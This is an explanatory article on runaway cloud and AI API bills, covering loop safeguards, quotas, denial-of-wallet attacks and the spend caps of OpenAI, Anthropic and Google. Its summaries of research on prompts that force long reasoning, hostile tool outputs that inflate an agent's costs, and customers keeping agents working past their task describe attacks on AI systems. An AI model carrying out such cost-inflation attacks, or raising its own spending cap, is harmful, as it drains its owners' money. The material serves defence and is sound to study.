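Ordinary software got into expensive loops long before agents did. The file-editing program in the Good Tech Things essay made no decisions. It kept triggering itself because its author had connected its output to its trigger.

AWS Lambda has had a safeguard against this kind of loop since 2023. It attaches a tracing record to events that pass between functions and certain other AWS services, so Lambda can detect when a function's output starts the same function again. After about 16 runs in one chain, it blocks the next run and notifies the owner. Sixteen runs of a small function usually cost less than a cent, so the loop ends long before it uses up a budget.

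The safeguard is on by default, but it works only if the tracing record is passed along at every step of the loop. It covers loops through Amazon's message queues, and Amazon later extended it to S3 file storage. A loop that passes through an unsupported service, such as the DynamoDB database, can continue.

The cloud provider would not have recognized either agent's loop. An agent usually runs in separate software that sends the provider a new request each time. No record connects the fifth deployment of a template to the fourth, and each is a valid request that a customer might make on purpose, for instance to set up a test copy of a website. The accounting agent's calls may also have differed from one another as it tried different corrections. The software running the agent can detect the repetition more easily because it has information showing that the agent is still working on the same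 record.

### Refusing a launch before it has a price

A provider can refuse a request to launch a server before the server costs anything. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who publicized the Bedrock theft, argued in InfoQ that existing controls of this kind could have prevented both that incident and the DN42 bill.

InfoQ recommends starting with a separate account for each agent. On AWS, an organization can hold many member accounts and set different rules for each. If an agent has its own account, the organization can forbid expensive servers there without affecting the company website. In an emergency, the organization can shut down everything in that account without working out which resources belong to the agent.

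Separation alone doesn't limit spending, though, and the organization still pays the bill. It is also harder to arrange when the agent's job involves shared systems. The accounting agent would still have needed access to the company's ledger from a separate account. Letting it read the ledger and propose corrections, but not make them, would have protected the transactions without reducing the number of paid calls.

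Service control policies limit what anyone in an organization's member accounts may do, and they can block any request to launch a server above a certain size. Such a policy would have blocked all five of the DN42 agent's servers at the first attempt, and every later copy. These policies don't apply to the organization's main account, and someone with a single personal account has no member accounts to apply them to. That person can put the same restriction in the key's permissions, as the DN42 operator promised to do for the next agent.

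A size limit doesn't restrict the number of servers, so an agent that can't launch one server with 48 processors may launch twelve with 4 each. The twelve would cost about as much as the one, because AWS prices servers in the m8g family roughly in proportion to their size. The policy also doesn't cover load balancers, functions or outgoing traffic unless someone writes rules for them.

Quotas can limit how many servers an agent starts. AWS counts ordinary servers against a quota of virtual processors, and the DN42 agent's first five servers had 240 in total. With a quota of 240, AWS would have accepted those five and refused the second set. The first five would still have been wasted, at a cost of about $260 a day.

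However, a quota limits how fast an agent can spend, not the total. If the operator had left those five servers running, they would have cost more than $6,531 by the 26th day. AWS also applies this quota separately in each region, so an agent that reaches it in Virginia may be able to launch more servers in Ireland or Singapore. An agent with full access can also request a higher quota. For the limit to hold, the agent's permissions must block it from requesting increases and from using regions it doesn't need.

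For the accounting agent, the equivalent would have been a limit on calls per minute. The agent averaged at least 250 calls a minute. A limit of 10 would have cut its spending to about $33 a minute, or $2,000 an hour, and given someone time to notice. The same limit would also slow the agent down when it was working properly.

InfoQ recommends alerts for launches that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly wrong. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, can trigger a message within minutes of a launch. InfoQ suggests setting up alerts for new servers, new CloudFormation sets and calls to AI models before the agent gets its first key. In the DN42 scan, such an alert could have reached the operator soon after the first five servers started, and again with each new set.

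The alert's value depends on how quickly the servers are shut down. At the DN42 average of $272 an hour, an operator who read the message and shut everything down within 15 minutes would have spent about $68 after the launch. An operator who was asleep for eight hours would have spent about $2,180. A program that stops the servers when the alert arrives removes this delay, but it may also stop servers that somebody needed.

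Launch alerts also miss costs that grow without a launch, such as when a server that is already running sends more and more traffic. The accounting agent may not have launched anything. An alert on every model call would be little use at 250 calls a minute, so the customer would have to set it to trigger only when the count was unusually high. InfoQ similarly suggests looking for unusual spending on Bedrock alone, where a sudden increase stands out more than it does in the account's total, but this still depends on billing data.

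Kelly points out that policies and quotas can refuse a request immediately but don't account for how much a particular run of the agent has already spent, and none of the other controls does either. Some companies address this with a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the services it pays for. One gateway, Helicone, can limit requests to AI models by number or by estimated cost over periods as short as a minute. If the accounting agent's calls were model calls, a gateway like this could have stopped it after a minute or two. It would have missed the servers the DN42 agent rented, because they came directly from AWS.

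Kelly's employer sells a broader gateway that checks an agent's use of tools, including cloud services, and can hold a request until a person approves it. Kelly says the product's budget feature counts spending on models but not the cloud bill, so the gateway can limit server spending only by refusing requests or holding them for approval. A person asked to approve five large servers for a hobby network might well have refused if the request had shown a price. But a gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. The DN42 agent had its own AWS key and could have bypassed a gateway unless the operator first took that key away.

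## Denial-of-wallet attacks: running up someone else's bill on purpose

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker sends traffic to someone else's pay-per-use service to run up the owner's bill. Suppose a shop's website lets visitors upload photos and shrinks them to thumbnails, and the shop pays its cloud provider a tiny amount for each photo. An attacker can upload millions of photos the same way any visitor would, and the shop has to pay for every one.

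Denial-of-wallet attacks grew out of denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends a site so many requests that it runs out of capacity and real visitors can't get in. Many cloud services now add capacity automatically as traffic rises, so the same attack may leave the site running normally while the owner pays for the extra capacity.

A denial-of-wallet attacker doesn't need to steal a key, because the victim's own software makes the paid requests with the victim's credentials. Replacing the key therefore doesn't help. The attack on Jesse Davies's app in April 2026 worked this way, if Davies is right that the attacker only sent requests to the app's public address. Whether it counts as denial of wallet depends on the attacker's motive, which nobody has established. The attacker may have wanted to hurt Davies or just to get free answers from Gemini, but the bill would have been the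 same.

*A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2008 blog post by the security writer Christofer Hoff, who called it "economic denial of sustainability". The term "denial of wallet" spread later with serverless computing, the model behind AWS Lambda, in which the provider runs a developer's functions on demand and charges for the time they run.

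### The 2021 simulations

Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) described the threat to serverless computing in detail in *Denial of Wallet*. Nobody had publicly reported such an attack at the time, so they adapted known denial-of-service methods and estimated what each could cost.

The simplest method is to flood the service with requests from one machine. Firewalls handle this fairly well by blocking any internet address that sends too many requests. To test this, the team built a small serverless platform on one desktop computer and attacked it from others on the same network. One attacking machine triggered more than 130,000 function runs in an hour. Limiting the requests from each address contained the damage from that machine.

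A denial-of-wallet attack can be slow because charges add up over a whole month, whereas a denial-of-service attack has to overwhelm its target all at once. Slow traffic is also harder to stop. Kelly and colleagues describe "leeches", programs that keep calling a function at a rate low enough to pass for normal use. An attacker can run them from many addresses, each below the firewall's limit. Some firewalls adjust their limits to recent traffic, but an attacker can raise those limits by increasing the rate gradually.

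An attacker can also make each request more expensive, for example by uploading a larger photo. In one test, a real thumbnail function on AWS Lambda took about 0.24 seconds to process a photo 540 pixels across, 2.95 seconds for one of 4,320 pixels, and 9.89 seconds for one of 8,640 pixels. The largest photo took about 41 times as long as the smallest. A limit on upload size would prevent this, but it has to allow the large photos that ordinary phones take.

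The team then used a price calculator to estimate the cost of a slow attack on the 2.95-second function. If 1,000 machines each sent 2,000 requests an hour, the owner would owe roughly $40,000 after a month and $400,000 to $500,000 after a year. The team did not run the attack at that scale.

Each machine in this example is slow, but together they send 48 million requests a day. The paper names small companies as the most likely targets. A small company would probably notice that much new traffic, but might mistake it for real growth. In one scenario in the paper, a rival fakes the growth of a start-up, which borrows money because of its apparent popularity and then loses the "users" when the attack stops.

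The paper's estimate is still roughly accurate. At AWS's current rates of $0.20 per million requests and about $0.0000167 per gigabyte-second (one gigabyte of memory in use for one second), running the function would cost about $35,700 over 30 days. The paper's total also includes charges for the gateway that passes requests to the function.

The paper describes functions as billed in steps of 100 milliseconds, but AWS now bills Lambda in steps of one millisecond. The change cut the running-time charge for a 28-millisecond run by 72%, because that run was previously billed as 100 milliseconds. For the 2.95-second function, the saving is under 2%.

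Dorsett and colleagues cite a software engineer's 2024 warning that a flood of requests to a private AWS storage folder could cost its owner up to $1,300 a day, even though AWS rejected every request. AWS has since stopped charging owners for rejected requests from outsiders.

### Defences, and how few researchers tried on a real cloud

When Dorsett and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research on denial of wallet in March 2025, they found only ten papers with enough technical depth to include. The defences they review each have a cost of their own:

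- **Rate limits** slow down a flood but can turn away customers on a busy day, and do little against slow attacks.
- **Time limits** on each function run stop requests from dragging on, but are hard to set for jobs whose length varies, such as data analysis.
- **Cost alerts** can reveal a slow attack, but people start to ignore them if they come too often.
- **Billing caps** work against every type of attack, but may shut off services when real demand jumps.

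A budget alert is more useful against a slow attack than against the thefts and runaway agents of 2026. The 1,000-machine attack would cost about $1,190 a day on Lambda, so an alert that arrived a day late could still prevent most of the $40,000 bill. The owner would also have to recognize the traffic as fake.

Much of the research therefore tries to tell fake traffic from real. One system, Gringotts, monitors measures such as processor and memory use, and identified attacks with over 95% accuracy in less than two seconds. Another, DoWNet, turns records of requests into heatmaps and classifies them as images, with 98% accuracy. But companies rarely disclose these attacks, so researchers have little real data and often generate artificial traffic instead. Real traffic is messier, so accuracy may be lower in practice. The review mentions tests on AWS for only two of the detection systems it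 describes, and lists no accuracy figures for one of them.

The other is the system in Lavi, Brodt and colleagues (2024), *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment*. The team ran a flight-booking application and a video-conversion application on AWS, and wrote scripts that imitated their users. They trained neural networks on AWS's logs of normal function runs to compress a sequence of steps and then reconstruct it. The networks reconstruct unfamiliar sequences badly, so the system raises an alarm when the error is large.

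The team then altered some functions to simulate attacks in about 10% of their runs. In the denial-of-wallet tests, a function repeated the same request to a data source many times, or ran four to five seconds longer than usual. The system detected all 2,061 attacks, of which 1,298 were denial of wallet and the rest data leaks or misuse of permissions. About 97% of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of normal activity. At that rate, an application with a million normal runs a day would trigger about 3,000 false alarms daily.

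These attacks came from functions that an intruder had already taken over. An outsider who sends ordinary requests to a healthy function only increases the number of ordinary logs. The system would probably miss this kind of attack because it judges each run by the steps in that run.

Few companies seem to be looking for these attacks. Dorsett and colleagues surveyed security and network professionals in Australia. All of them knew about conventional distributed denial-of-service attacks, but only 13.6% had heard of denial of wallet, and none could say whether it had happened to their organization. The sample was probably small, since the percentages fit 22 respondents. The answers still suggest that a lack of reports is weak evidence that the attacks are rare.

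### Short questions with long answers

A thumbnail function does roughly the same work for every photo of a given size, but a language model may write ten words in reply to one short question and ten thousand in reply to another. Many newer models also generate reasoning text before they answer, which adds to the cost.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short prompts that make other models reason for a very long time. They tested the prompts on ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one version, the prompts averaged 60 tokens and drew replies averaging 17,096 tokens, about 287 times as long. Overall, the attacks drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions. The prompts read like normal puzzles, and a filter designed to catch such attacks flagged only 0.2% of those tested.

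An attacker could get much of this effect just by asking hard questions. Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition drew responses averaging 11,926 tokens, about 70% as long as the responses to the 60-token prompts. A filter that blocked hard questions would also block people with legitimate reasons to ask them.

Agents can multiply the cost further because they usually send the model the whole conversation so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent resends a total of 45,000 tokens over 10 steps and 190,000 over 20, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the resent tokens.

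Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested attacks that exploit this. They assumed that the attacker controls an online tool the victim's agent already uses, such as a search service, and can choose what it returns. Attack sessions cost $0.82 on average, about 59 times as much as ordinary sessions, which averaged $0.014. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary session, at $0.025.

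The paper's headline figure of 14,293 times compares all the text the model read during a session with the very short text it read in the first call. The dollar figures are a better guide to the owner's loss, though they are based on only nine ordinary sessions and leave out the discounts many providers give for rereading recent text. For example, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, text that Claude Opus 5.5 rereads from a temporary store costs 5% of the normal input price.

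Attackers can also be paying customers. Many software companies charge a flat subscription for an agent and pay a model provider for each token it uses. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer could keep such an agent working after it had finished its task. In the worst case, the agent made almost 94 times as many requests as it needed. In another test, it went from 5 tool calls to 200, the most the test allowed. The agent still completed the original task, so a company that checked only the results would have seen nothing wrong.

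### What one request costs at current prices

The table compares the thumbnail function with three of Anthropic's models. The function has half a gigabyte of memory and runs for 2.95 seconds. Each model receives a 60-token question and generates a 17,096-token reply, the averages that Liu and colleagues measured. They did not test all of these models, whose replies might be longer or shorter. The daily figures assume that one attacking machine sends 2,000 requests an hour, and exclude free allowances.

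| Service | Cost per request | Cost per day | Requests needed to spend $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail function on AWS Lambda | $0.000025 | $1.19 | About 4 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.086 | $4,106 | 1,170 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.171 | $8,212 | 585 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.342 | $16,424 | 293 |

A request to Opus 5.5 costs about 13,800 times as much as a run of the function. An attacker needs hundreds of machines to run up a serious bill through the function, but only one to do it through a chatbot. Davies was charged a similar amount per request, up to A$0.43 for each one the attacker sent.

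The high cost comes mostly from the model's price, not the clever prompt. If an ordinary reply is six to seven times shorter, it costs about 5 cents on Opus 5.5, and a machine sending ordinary questions at the same rate would still cost the owner about $2,500 a day.

The owner can limit the length of each reply. A limit of 1,000 tokens would cut the cost of the long Opus 5.5 reply from 34 cents to 2 cents, and the daily bill from $16,424 to about $970. But Liu and colleagues warn that tight limits also cut off real users' answers partway through hard problems. A 1,000-token limit might suit a shop's customer-service bot but not a mathematics tutor.

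### A large bill or an outage

A hard cap limits the bill, but an attacker can trigger it with very little traffic, and it then shuts out real customers along with the attacker. Kelly and colleagues noted in 2021 that limits on running time and request rates can likewise turn a denial-of-wallet attack back into denial of service.

Suppose the owner of a chatbot that uses Opus 5.5 sets a cap of $100 a month. An attacker who sends 2,000 long requests an hour can reach the cap in less than nine minutes, after 293 requests. The chatbot then stays offline until the owner raises the cap or the month ends, whereas without the cap those requests would barely have slowed it.

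If the cap takes effect late, the owner gets both the outage and a large bill. This attack costs about $684 an hour, so a 10-minute delay adds $114 to the $100, while a 24-hour delay adds $16,424.

Whether to accept the outage depends on what an hour offline costs. A student with a hobby project loses little by shutting it down and should set a low cap. A shop that earns $2,000 an hour through its chatbot would do better to pay the $684 an hour and stay open while its engineers block the attacker. But the attacker might use ten machines instead of one and raise the cost to $6,840 an hour, so the shop also needs a cap, though a higher one.

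A daily cap shortens the outage. If the owner replaces the $100 monthly cap with one of $3.33 a day, the chatbot comes back every morning. The attacker can take it down again with ten requests, but has to repeat the attack each day, which gives the owner more chances to find and block the source.

The owner can also limit what goes offline. Dorsett and colleagues describe caps that turn off less important functions first. A shop could cap only its chatbot, so that customers can still browse and pay after an attacker has used up the chatbot's budget. Google's 2026 caps can pause one service in one project. This approach helps less when the chatbot is the whole business.

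Agents raise the same problem within a single task. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate jobs with a fixed limit of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. It completed 22 under a policy that released more money only when the software running the agent could verify that it had made progress. The test was small and used one model, and the policy works only where progress can be checked. Software can check whether an agent has updated a customer record, but it is much harder to check whether a conversation with a stranger is making progress.

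For a public chatbot, a limit on each user may work better. If each account can ask 20 questions a day, an attacker with one account can spend at most $6.84 a day on Opus 5.5, which leaves the rest of the budget for other people. Fifteen accounts could use up $100 in a day, so the protection depends on how hard it is to create accounts. A program can create 15 in minutes if sign-up requires only an email address. Asking for a phone number or a payment card makes fake accounts more expensive but also drives away some real customers.

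## Limits on model APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini

A model API is the easiest kind of cloud service to cap. Every request carries a key, so the provider can look up the account and refuse the request before the model generates any output. A company that reaches its limit loses its chatbot for a while, but it keeps its data and has no idle servers adding to the bill. The cost of persistent resources (P in the overshoot formula) is therefore close to zero. It isn't exactly zero because Google charges for the time it stores text that a customer wants to reuse, and OpenAI charges by the minute for the containers in which its models run code.

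Pricing is simpler too. Providers publish a price per million tokens, so they can calculate a charge by multiplying the token count by that price. They also have to count tokens quickly to apply their rate limits. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, according to its *Rate limits*.

The provider can't know in advance how long a reply will be, though. It may accept a request when the account has one cent left, and the reply may cost 34 cents, like the long Opus 5.5 replies in the previous section. A thousand such replies in progress at once would add $342 to the bill. Spending on a model API can therefore go slightly over a cap, but the reasons server caps are hard mostly don't apply.

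### OpenAI's caps, withdrawn and restored

OpenAI introduced projects on April 16, 2024, to let organizations separate their keys and usage into groups. At first only Enterprise customers could set cost limits on a project. Pay-as-you-go customers got the same option on May 15, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Once a project passes its monthly limit, "subsequent API requests will be rejected", according to the settings page quoted in *OpenAI*, a blog post by the software developer Willison (2024). Willison had long wanted this option because it let developers publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it went viral.

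OpenAI later turned the caps into alerts without saying so in its changelog. The closest entry, on April 30, 2025, announces "Enhanced API Budget Alerts & Auto-recharge Limits". Customers found out for themselves and complained on OpenAI's developer forum.

The forum threads make the order of events clearer than their dates. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a customer reported that the organization-wide limit had become an alert without notice, and someone replied that projects could still have a limit. In a later thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer set a $1 budget on a test project and exceeded it. A warning email arrived, but the calls kept working. OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits were only notifications and that the documentation was wrong. In *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a customer quoted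 help text that describes budgets as "soft spending thresholds".

Customers disagree about when the project limits stopped working. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one participant wrote that no hard limit had worked for about a year. Another insisted that project limits had worked until five days earlier, usually cutting off requests a few minutes and a few dollars late. That customer had just seen a project spend $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap.

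The thread is undated, but one participant mentions that Google has working budget limits, which suggests that it was written after Google launched its Gemini caps in March 2026. A year earlier would be close to the April 2025 changelog entry. But PPC Land wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI's monthly caps still halted access, which matches what the second customer described. OpenAI may have stopped enforcing the caps on different accounts at different times, but it hasn't confirmed this.

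OpenAI hasn't given a reason in the changelog either. One forum participant guessed that late usage data had made the limits unreliable. Another pointed out that OpenAI still cut off organizations when they reached the monthly ceiling it had set for them, so it clearly had the technology. The second point is hard to rebut. Customers who missed the old caps knew the caps took effect a few dollars late and were happy with that.

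On July 22, 2026, OpenAI brought back enforced spending limits for organizations and projects. An organization limit covers all of its projects, while a project limit covers only that project's requests. Once recorded spending reaches a limit, the requests it covers fail with error 429 ("too many requests") until someone raises or removes the limit or the next monthly cycle begins. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement "is not instantaneous" and that spending can "slightly exceed" the limit, but gives no figure for the delay or the excess.

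Error 429 can also mean that requests are coming too fast, in which case waiting a few seconds helps. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* therefore lists separate codes for a customer's organization limit, a project limit, a limit set by OpenAI and an empty credit balance. An agent that checks the code can stop and ask for help instead of retrying until the end of the month.

The new limits aren't enforced by default. A customer who sets a monthly limit of $200 gets only an alert unless they also turn on "Enforce a hard limit", which stops requests, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. A project's owner can set its limit, and the organization's owner can set limits for both the project and the organization. A program with an admin key can delete the organization's limit in a single request, according to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*. An agent doesn't need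 an admin key to use the models, so there is little reason to give it one.

### Prepaid credit and refills

According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, most of its customers pay in advance. If a customer buys $50 of credit and leaves auto-reload off, a thief or a malfunctioning agent can spend no more than about $50.

OpenAI also sells credit in advance, which gave customers some protection while their budgets only triggered alerts. *I'd like OpenAI to allow setting a hard limit as well*, another forum thread, quotes a statement on OpenAI's billing page that requests would stop when the balance reached $0. However, the whole organization shared one balance, so one project could spend money meant for another.

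The cutoff at zero may also have failed at least once. In April 2026 a software engineer posted *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026) on the same forum. The engineer had been running an automated agent on a server and reported that OpenAI kept adding charges after the $5 had run out. The figures come only from the customer, but they are a reason not to treat a small prepaid balance as a guaranteed spending limit.

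Google switched many Gemini customers to prepaid credit in 2026. It began with new billing accounts in the United States, according to Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*. Since March 23, new users of AI Studio may have to prepay, and Google is moving existing developer accounts over too. A customer can hold at most $5,000 of credit. Customers with a good payment history can switch back to postpaid billing once they reach the higher usage tiers, which have the highest spending ceilings.

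When a Gemini balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the billing account stops working at once. A careless test in one project can use up the balance and take down the company's main app. The prepaid credit covers only Gemini. Other Google Cloud services on the same billing account stay postpaid, so an agent with access to them could use up its Gemini credit and still rent servers that the company pays for later.

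Auto-reload weakens this protection. If an Anthropic customer sets it to restore the balance to $100 whenever it falls to $20, a thief who spends $8 a minute would trigger a new $80 purchase every 10 minutes.

Google lets customers set a monthly limit on these automatic purchases. A customer with $50 of credit and a $100 limit can lose about $150 before Google turns off auto-reload until the next month. Manual purchases don't count towards the limit. OpenAI has a similar setting, which one customer in the thread about the missing buttons recommended as the only remaining way to control spending.

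### Ceilings that the provider sets

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set a monthly limit for each usage tier and move customers to higher tiers as they pay more or build up a record of use.

| Provider | Monthly ceiling | How customers qualify |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Build: $500<br>Launch: $5,000<br>Grow: $200,000 | Total credit purchases of $5, $100 and $500 |
| Anthropic | Start: $500<br>Build: $1,000<br>Scale: $200,000 | Usage history and account standing |
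| Gemini | Tier 1: $250<br>Tier 2: $2,000<br>Tier 3: $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Tier 1: a linked billing account<br>Tier 2: $100 paid and 3 days since the first payment<br>Tier 3: $1,000 paid and 30 days since the first payment |

The limits on the lowest tiers protect small customers fairly well. A student on Gemini's Tier 1 can lose roughly $250 in a month, which is unpleasant but not ruinous. The limits on the top tiers are far too high to protect a small business, and a customer can reach those tiers without spending much.

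In OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the largest increase is the last one, which raises a customer's ceiling from $5,000 to $200,000 once they have bought $500 of credit in total. A small company that buys $20 a month would reach that total in 25 months. The page lists no waiting period, so if auto-reload purchases count towards the total, a thief could also trigger the upgrade, much as the attack on Jesse Davies's app raised his Gemini tier.

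A ceiling can also block a customer who has qualified for a higher one. *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED* describes a developer whose image generation service stopped working in April 2026 with an error saying that the account had passed its monthly cap. The developer's cost report showed $226.97, below the Tier 1 ceiling of $250, though real spending may have passed $250 because Google's cost graphs can take up to 24 hours to update. The developer had paid enough to qualify for Tier 2, which has a $2,000 ceiling. The billing page already listed the account as Tier 2, but the rate limit page still showed Tier 1.

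### Limits on one project or workspace

Anthropic customers who want a monthly limit below their tier's ceiling have to set it themselves. They can also divide their usage into workspaces, which are similar to OpenAI's projects. A company could give an agent its own workspace with a $200 limit, and the rest of the company could keep using Claude after the agent reached it.

In the default workspace, the limit might not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Managed Agents (agents hosted by Anthropic), requests made from the Console (Anthropic's website for developers), and some use of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent). The organization's overall limit covers all of this usage. A company that wants to cap an agent should therefore put it in a separate workspace and keep an organization limit as a backup.

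Google announced its project caps for Gemini, which have a 10-minute delay, on March 16, 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Customers set these monthly caps in AI Studio, separately from the caps in Google Cloud Billing.

Google's *Billing* adds that long-running tasks, such as agent sessions and batch jobs, may go past a project cap. In a batch job, the customer submits many requests together and Google processes them later. A customer can queue up to 5 million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tier 1, and up to a billion on Tier 3. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a full queue would cost $5 on Tier 1 and $1,000 on Tier 3. Google doesn't say how much of a queue it would finish after the project reached its cap.

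Anyone with the editor role on a project can change its cap, so an agent with that role could raise its own cap. Moving a project to a different billing account also gets around the cap, because the cap stays in place but the spending counted against it resets to zero. If someone had permission to move it, a project with a $200 cap could spend $200 on one account and another $200 on the next in the same month.

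A cap can also limit the damage from a provider's billing error. In August 2025, before the Gemini caps existed, a pricing error led Google to charge developers for images they never generated. PPC Land reports that one developer described more than $70,000 in charges, and that another's debt grew by $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted all their keys. Google promised refunds, though some customers waited months. A $100 cap would have kept the false charges much smaller, but it would also have shut down an app whose real usage came to only a few dollars.

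### How fast a key can spend

On a model API, the bound that rate limits put on burn rate is fairly easy to calculate. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the Start tier, Anthropic accepts up to 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for this model. If someone uses all of both:

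**0.5 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $8 a minute**

That is $480 an hour. The table shows how long a stolen key would take to reach a $200 limit set by the customer, and how long to reach Anthropic's own ceiling.

| Tier | Highest burn rate | Time to a $200 limit | Anthropic's ceiling | Time to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $8 a minute | 25 minutes | $500 | 63 minutes |
| Build | $24 a minute | 8 minutes | $1,000 | 42 minutes |
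| Scale | $64 a minute | 3 minutes | $200,000 | 52 hours |

The $200 limit saves the customer at most $300 on the Start tier, but it could save $199,800 on the Scale tier. A thief would need more than two days at full speed to spend that much, and the company might notice in time, but the limit would stop the spending even if nobody noticed. If the limit took effect 10 minutes late, a thief at full speed would cost the customer an extra $80 on the Start tier and $640 on the Scale tier, more than three times the limit.

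These figures cover one model, but a key can often use several at once. Anthropic sets a separate rate limit for most of its current models. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but the Start tier allows four times as many tokens, so it can cost up to $16 a minute. A thief using both could spend $24 a minute and reach $200 in about 8 minutes.

Text that the model rereads from a cache raises the bound further, because it doesn't count towards Anthropic's limit on input tokens. These tokens cost only 20 cents per million on Fable 5.2, but the Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute. If each request reread 100,000 cached tokens, the total would be $80 a minute, ten times the result of the simple calculation. Few customers send requests that quickly, but agents reread long conversations at every step, so a company with many agents should include this cost in its estimate.

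A customer can reduce the bound by setting lower rate limits. If a workspace can use only 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens a minute, the most it can spend on Fable 5.2 falls to 80 cents a minute, not counting stored text. An agent would then take more than four hours to spend $200. OpenAI also lets customers choose which models a project may use, which would stop an agent that needs only a cheap model from using expensive ones.

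Without a figure, it is hard to judge how large a "slight" overshoot could be on OpenAI's top tier. The tier allows 40 million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI lists at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Usage on one key could therefore cost $400 to $2,000 a minute, depending on the mix, and reach a $200 limit in 6 to 30 seconds. If OpenAI took another minute to enforce the limit, the customer would owe at least $600 at that rate.

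Few stolen keys could reach that rate immediately, because both companies also limit how quickly usage can grow. Anthropic's "ramp limit" is the highest number of tokens per minute the organization has recently used on a model, plus a fixed step, so a quiet account can't immediately reach its full rate limit. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the step, and batch jobs are exempt. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers already using a million input tokens a minute should increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million takes more than two hours.

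Ramp limits mainly protect the providers' servers from sudden surges. They also give the owner of an account with little traffic some time to react to a theft, but they do little for a company whose traffic is already heavy, because a thief can start close to its normal peak.

Google goes further and limits the rate of spending in dollars. Its *Rate limits* lists the most a customer can spend on Gemini in any 10 minutes: $10 on Tier 1, $50 on Tier 2 and $200 on Tier 3. Google added this section to its documentation on June 23, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Because the limit is in dollars, customers don't have to work out the effect of token prices, different models or stored text. On Tier 1 a key can spend at most about $60 an hour, so it would take more than three hours to reach a $200 project cap and about four to reach the $250 ceiling.

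The 10-minute window is as long as the delay on project caps. Apart from batch jobs and agent sessions, a customer should overshoot a project cap by at most about $10 on Tier 1 and about $200 on Tier 3. The thief who used the Mexican company's key in February spent an average of $286 every 10 minutes, which would have exceeded even the Tier 3 limit.

But Google applies these limits only to some accounts, depending on their billing history and standing, and doesn't publish the criteria. It also doesn't explain how quickly it measures spending within the window. If its spending data were 10 minutes old, a thief could spend well over $10 before the limit took effect.

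### Customers who pay by invoice

Some Anthropic customers arrange with its sales team to pay by monthly invoice in arrears, so they have no prepaid balance that can run out. Anthropic's largest customers may also be on a Custom tier, which has no monthly ceiling unless they arrange one with their account team.

Google's invoiced customers can't buy prepaid credit for Gemini or use the spend caps in AI Studio, so a large company may have less protection than a student with $10 of prepaid credit. The company can still set lower rate limits, use the caps in Google Cloud Billing where they apply, or send its agents' requests through a gateway that tracks their cost. All of these take work to set up, and a company used to large monthly invoices may not notice for weeks that an agent has overspent.

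## Google Cloud's spend caps: pausing one service in one project

Before 2026, Google Cloud customers used programs to stop their services when their spending reached the budget. These programs relied on machine-readable budget updates from Google. According to eWeek's *Google Cloud Budget Notification Feature Helps Customers Limit Costs*, administrators could use these updates to cap a project's costs.

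### Cutting a project off from billing

The usual program, which Google Cloud still publishes, is short. Each budget message contains the cost so far and the budget amount. If the cost is higher, the program removes the billing account from the project.

Disconnecting billing takes down the whole project. As Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, if a test chatbot overspends, the project's databases, file storage and DNS records (which direct visitors to its website) go down too. Some resources may be lost permanently. The program that disconnects billing also shuts down if it runs in the same project. Afterwards, someone has to reconnect billing by hand and check what still works.

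The program also needs broad permissions. Google's script makes it an administrator of the billing account, so a program meant to limit spending on one test project can change billing for every project on the account. The Python version starts in simulation mode, in which it records that it has disabled billing but leaves billing on until the developer changes one setting.

Firebase's support staff suggested building a program like this to a developer whose app ran up an $800 bill in half an hour when thousands of people opened it. The developer replied in a feature request, *Allow setting a maximum amount per billing cycle*, that customers should not have to write code to limit their spending. The program probably wouldn't have prevented that bill, because budget messages can arrive hours after the spending.

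### From private preview to general availability

On April 22, 2026, McMullin and Gupta announced that Google would add spend caps to its budgets and invited customers to sign up for a private preview. They promised that the caps would pause requests but leave resources intact. They listed five services: AI Studio, Agent Platform (Google's service for building AI applications, formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions and Maps.

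Google opened the preview to everyone on July 27, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*, but it didn't cover Maps. By November the caps had reached general availability, meaning Google considered them finished. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists an API for managing caps and an automatic monthly reset among the additions. The caps still didn't cover Maps, so a business with an exposed Maps key could cap a thief's spending on Gemini but not on Maps.

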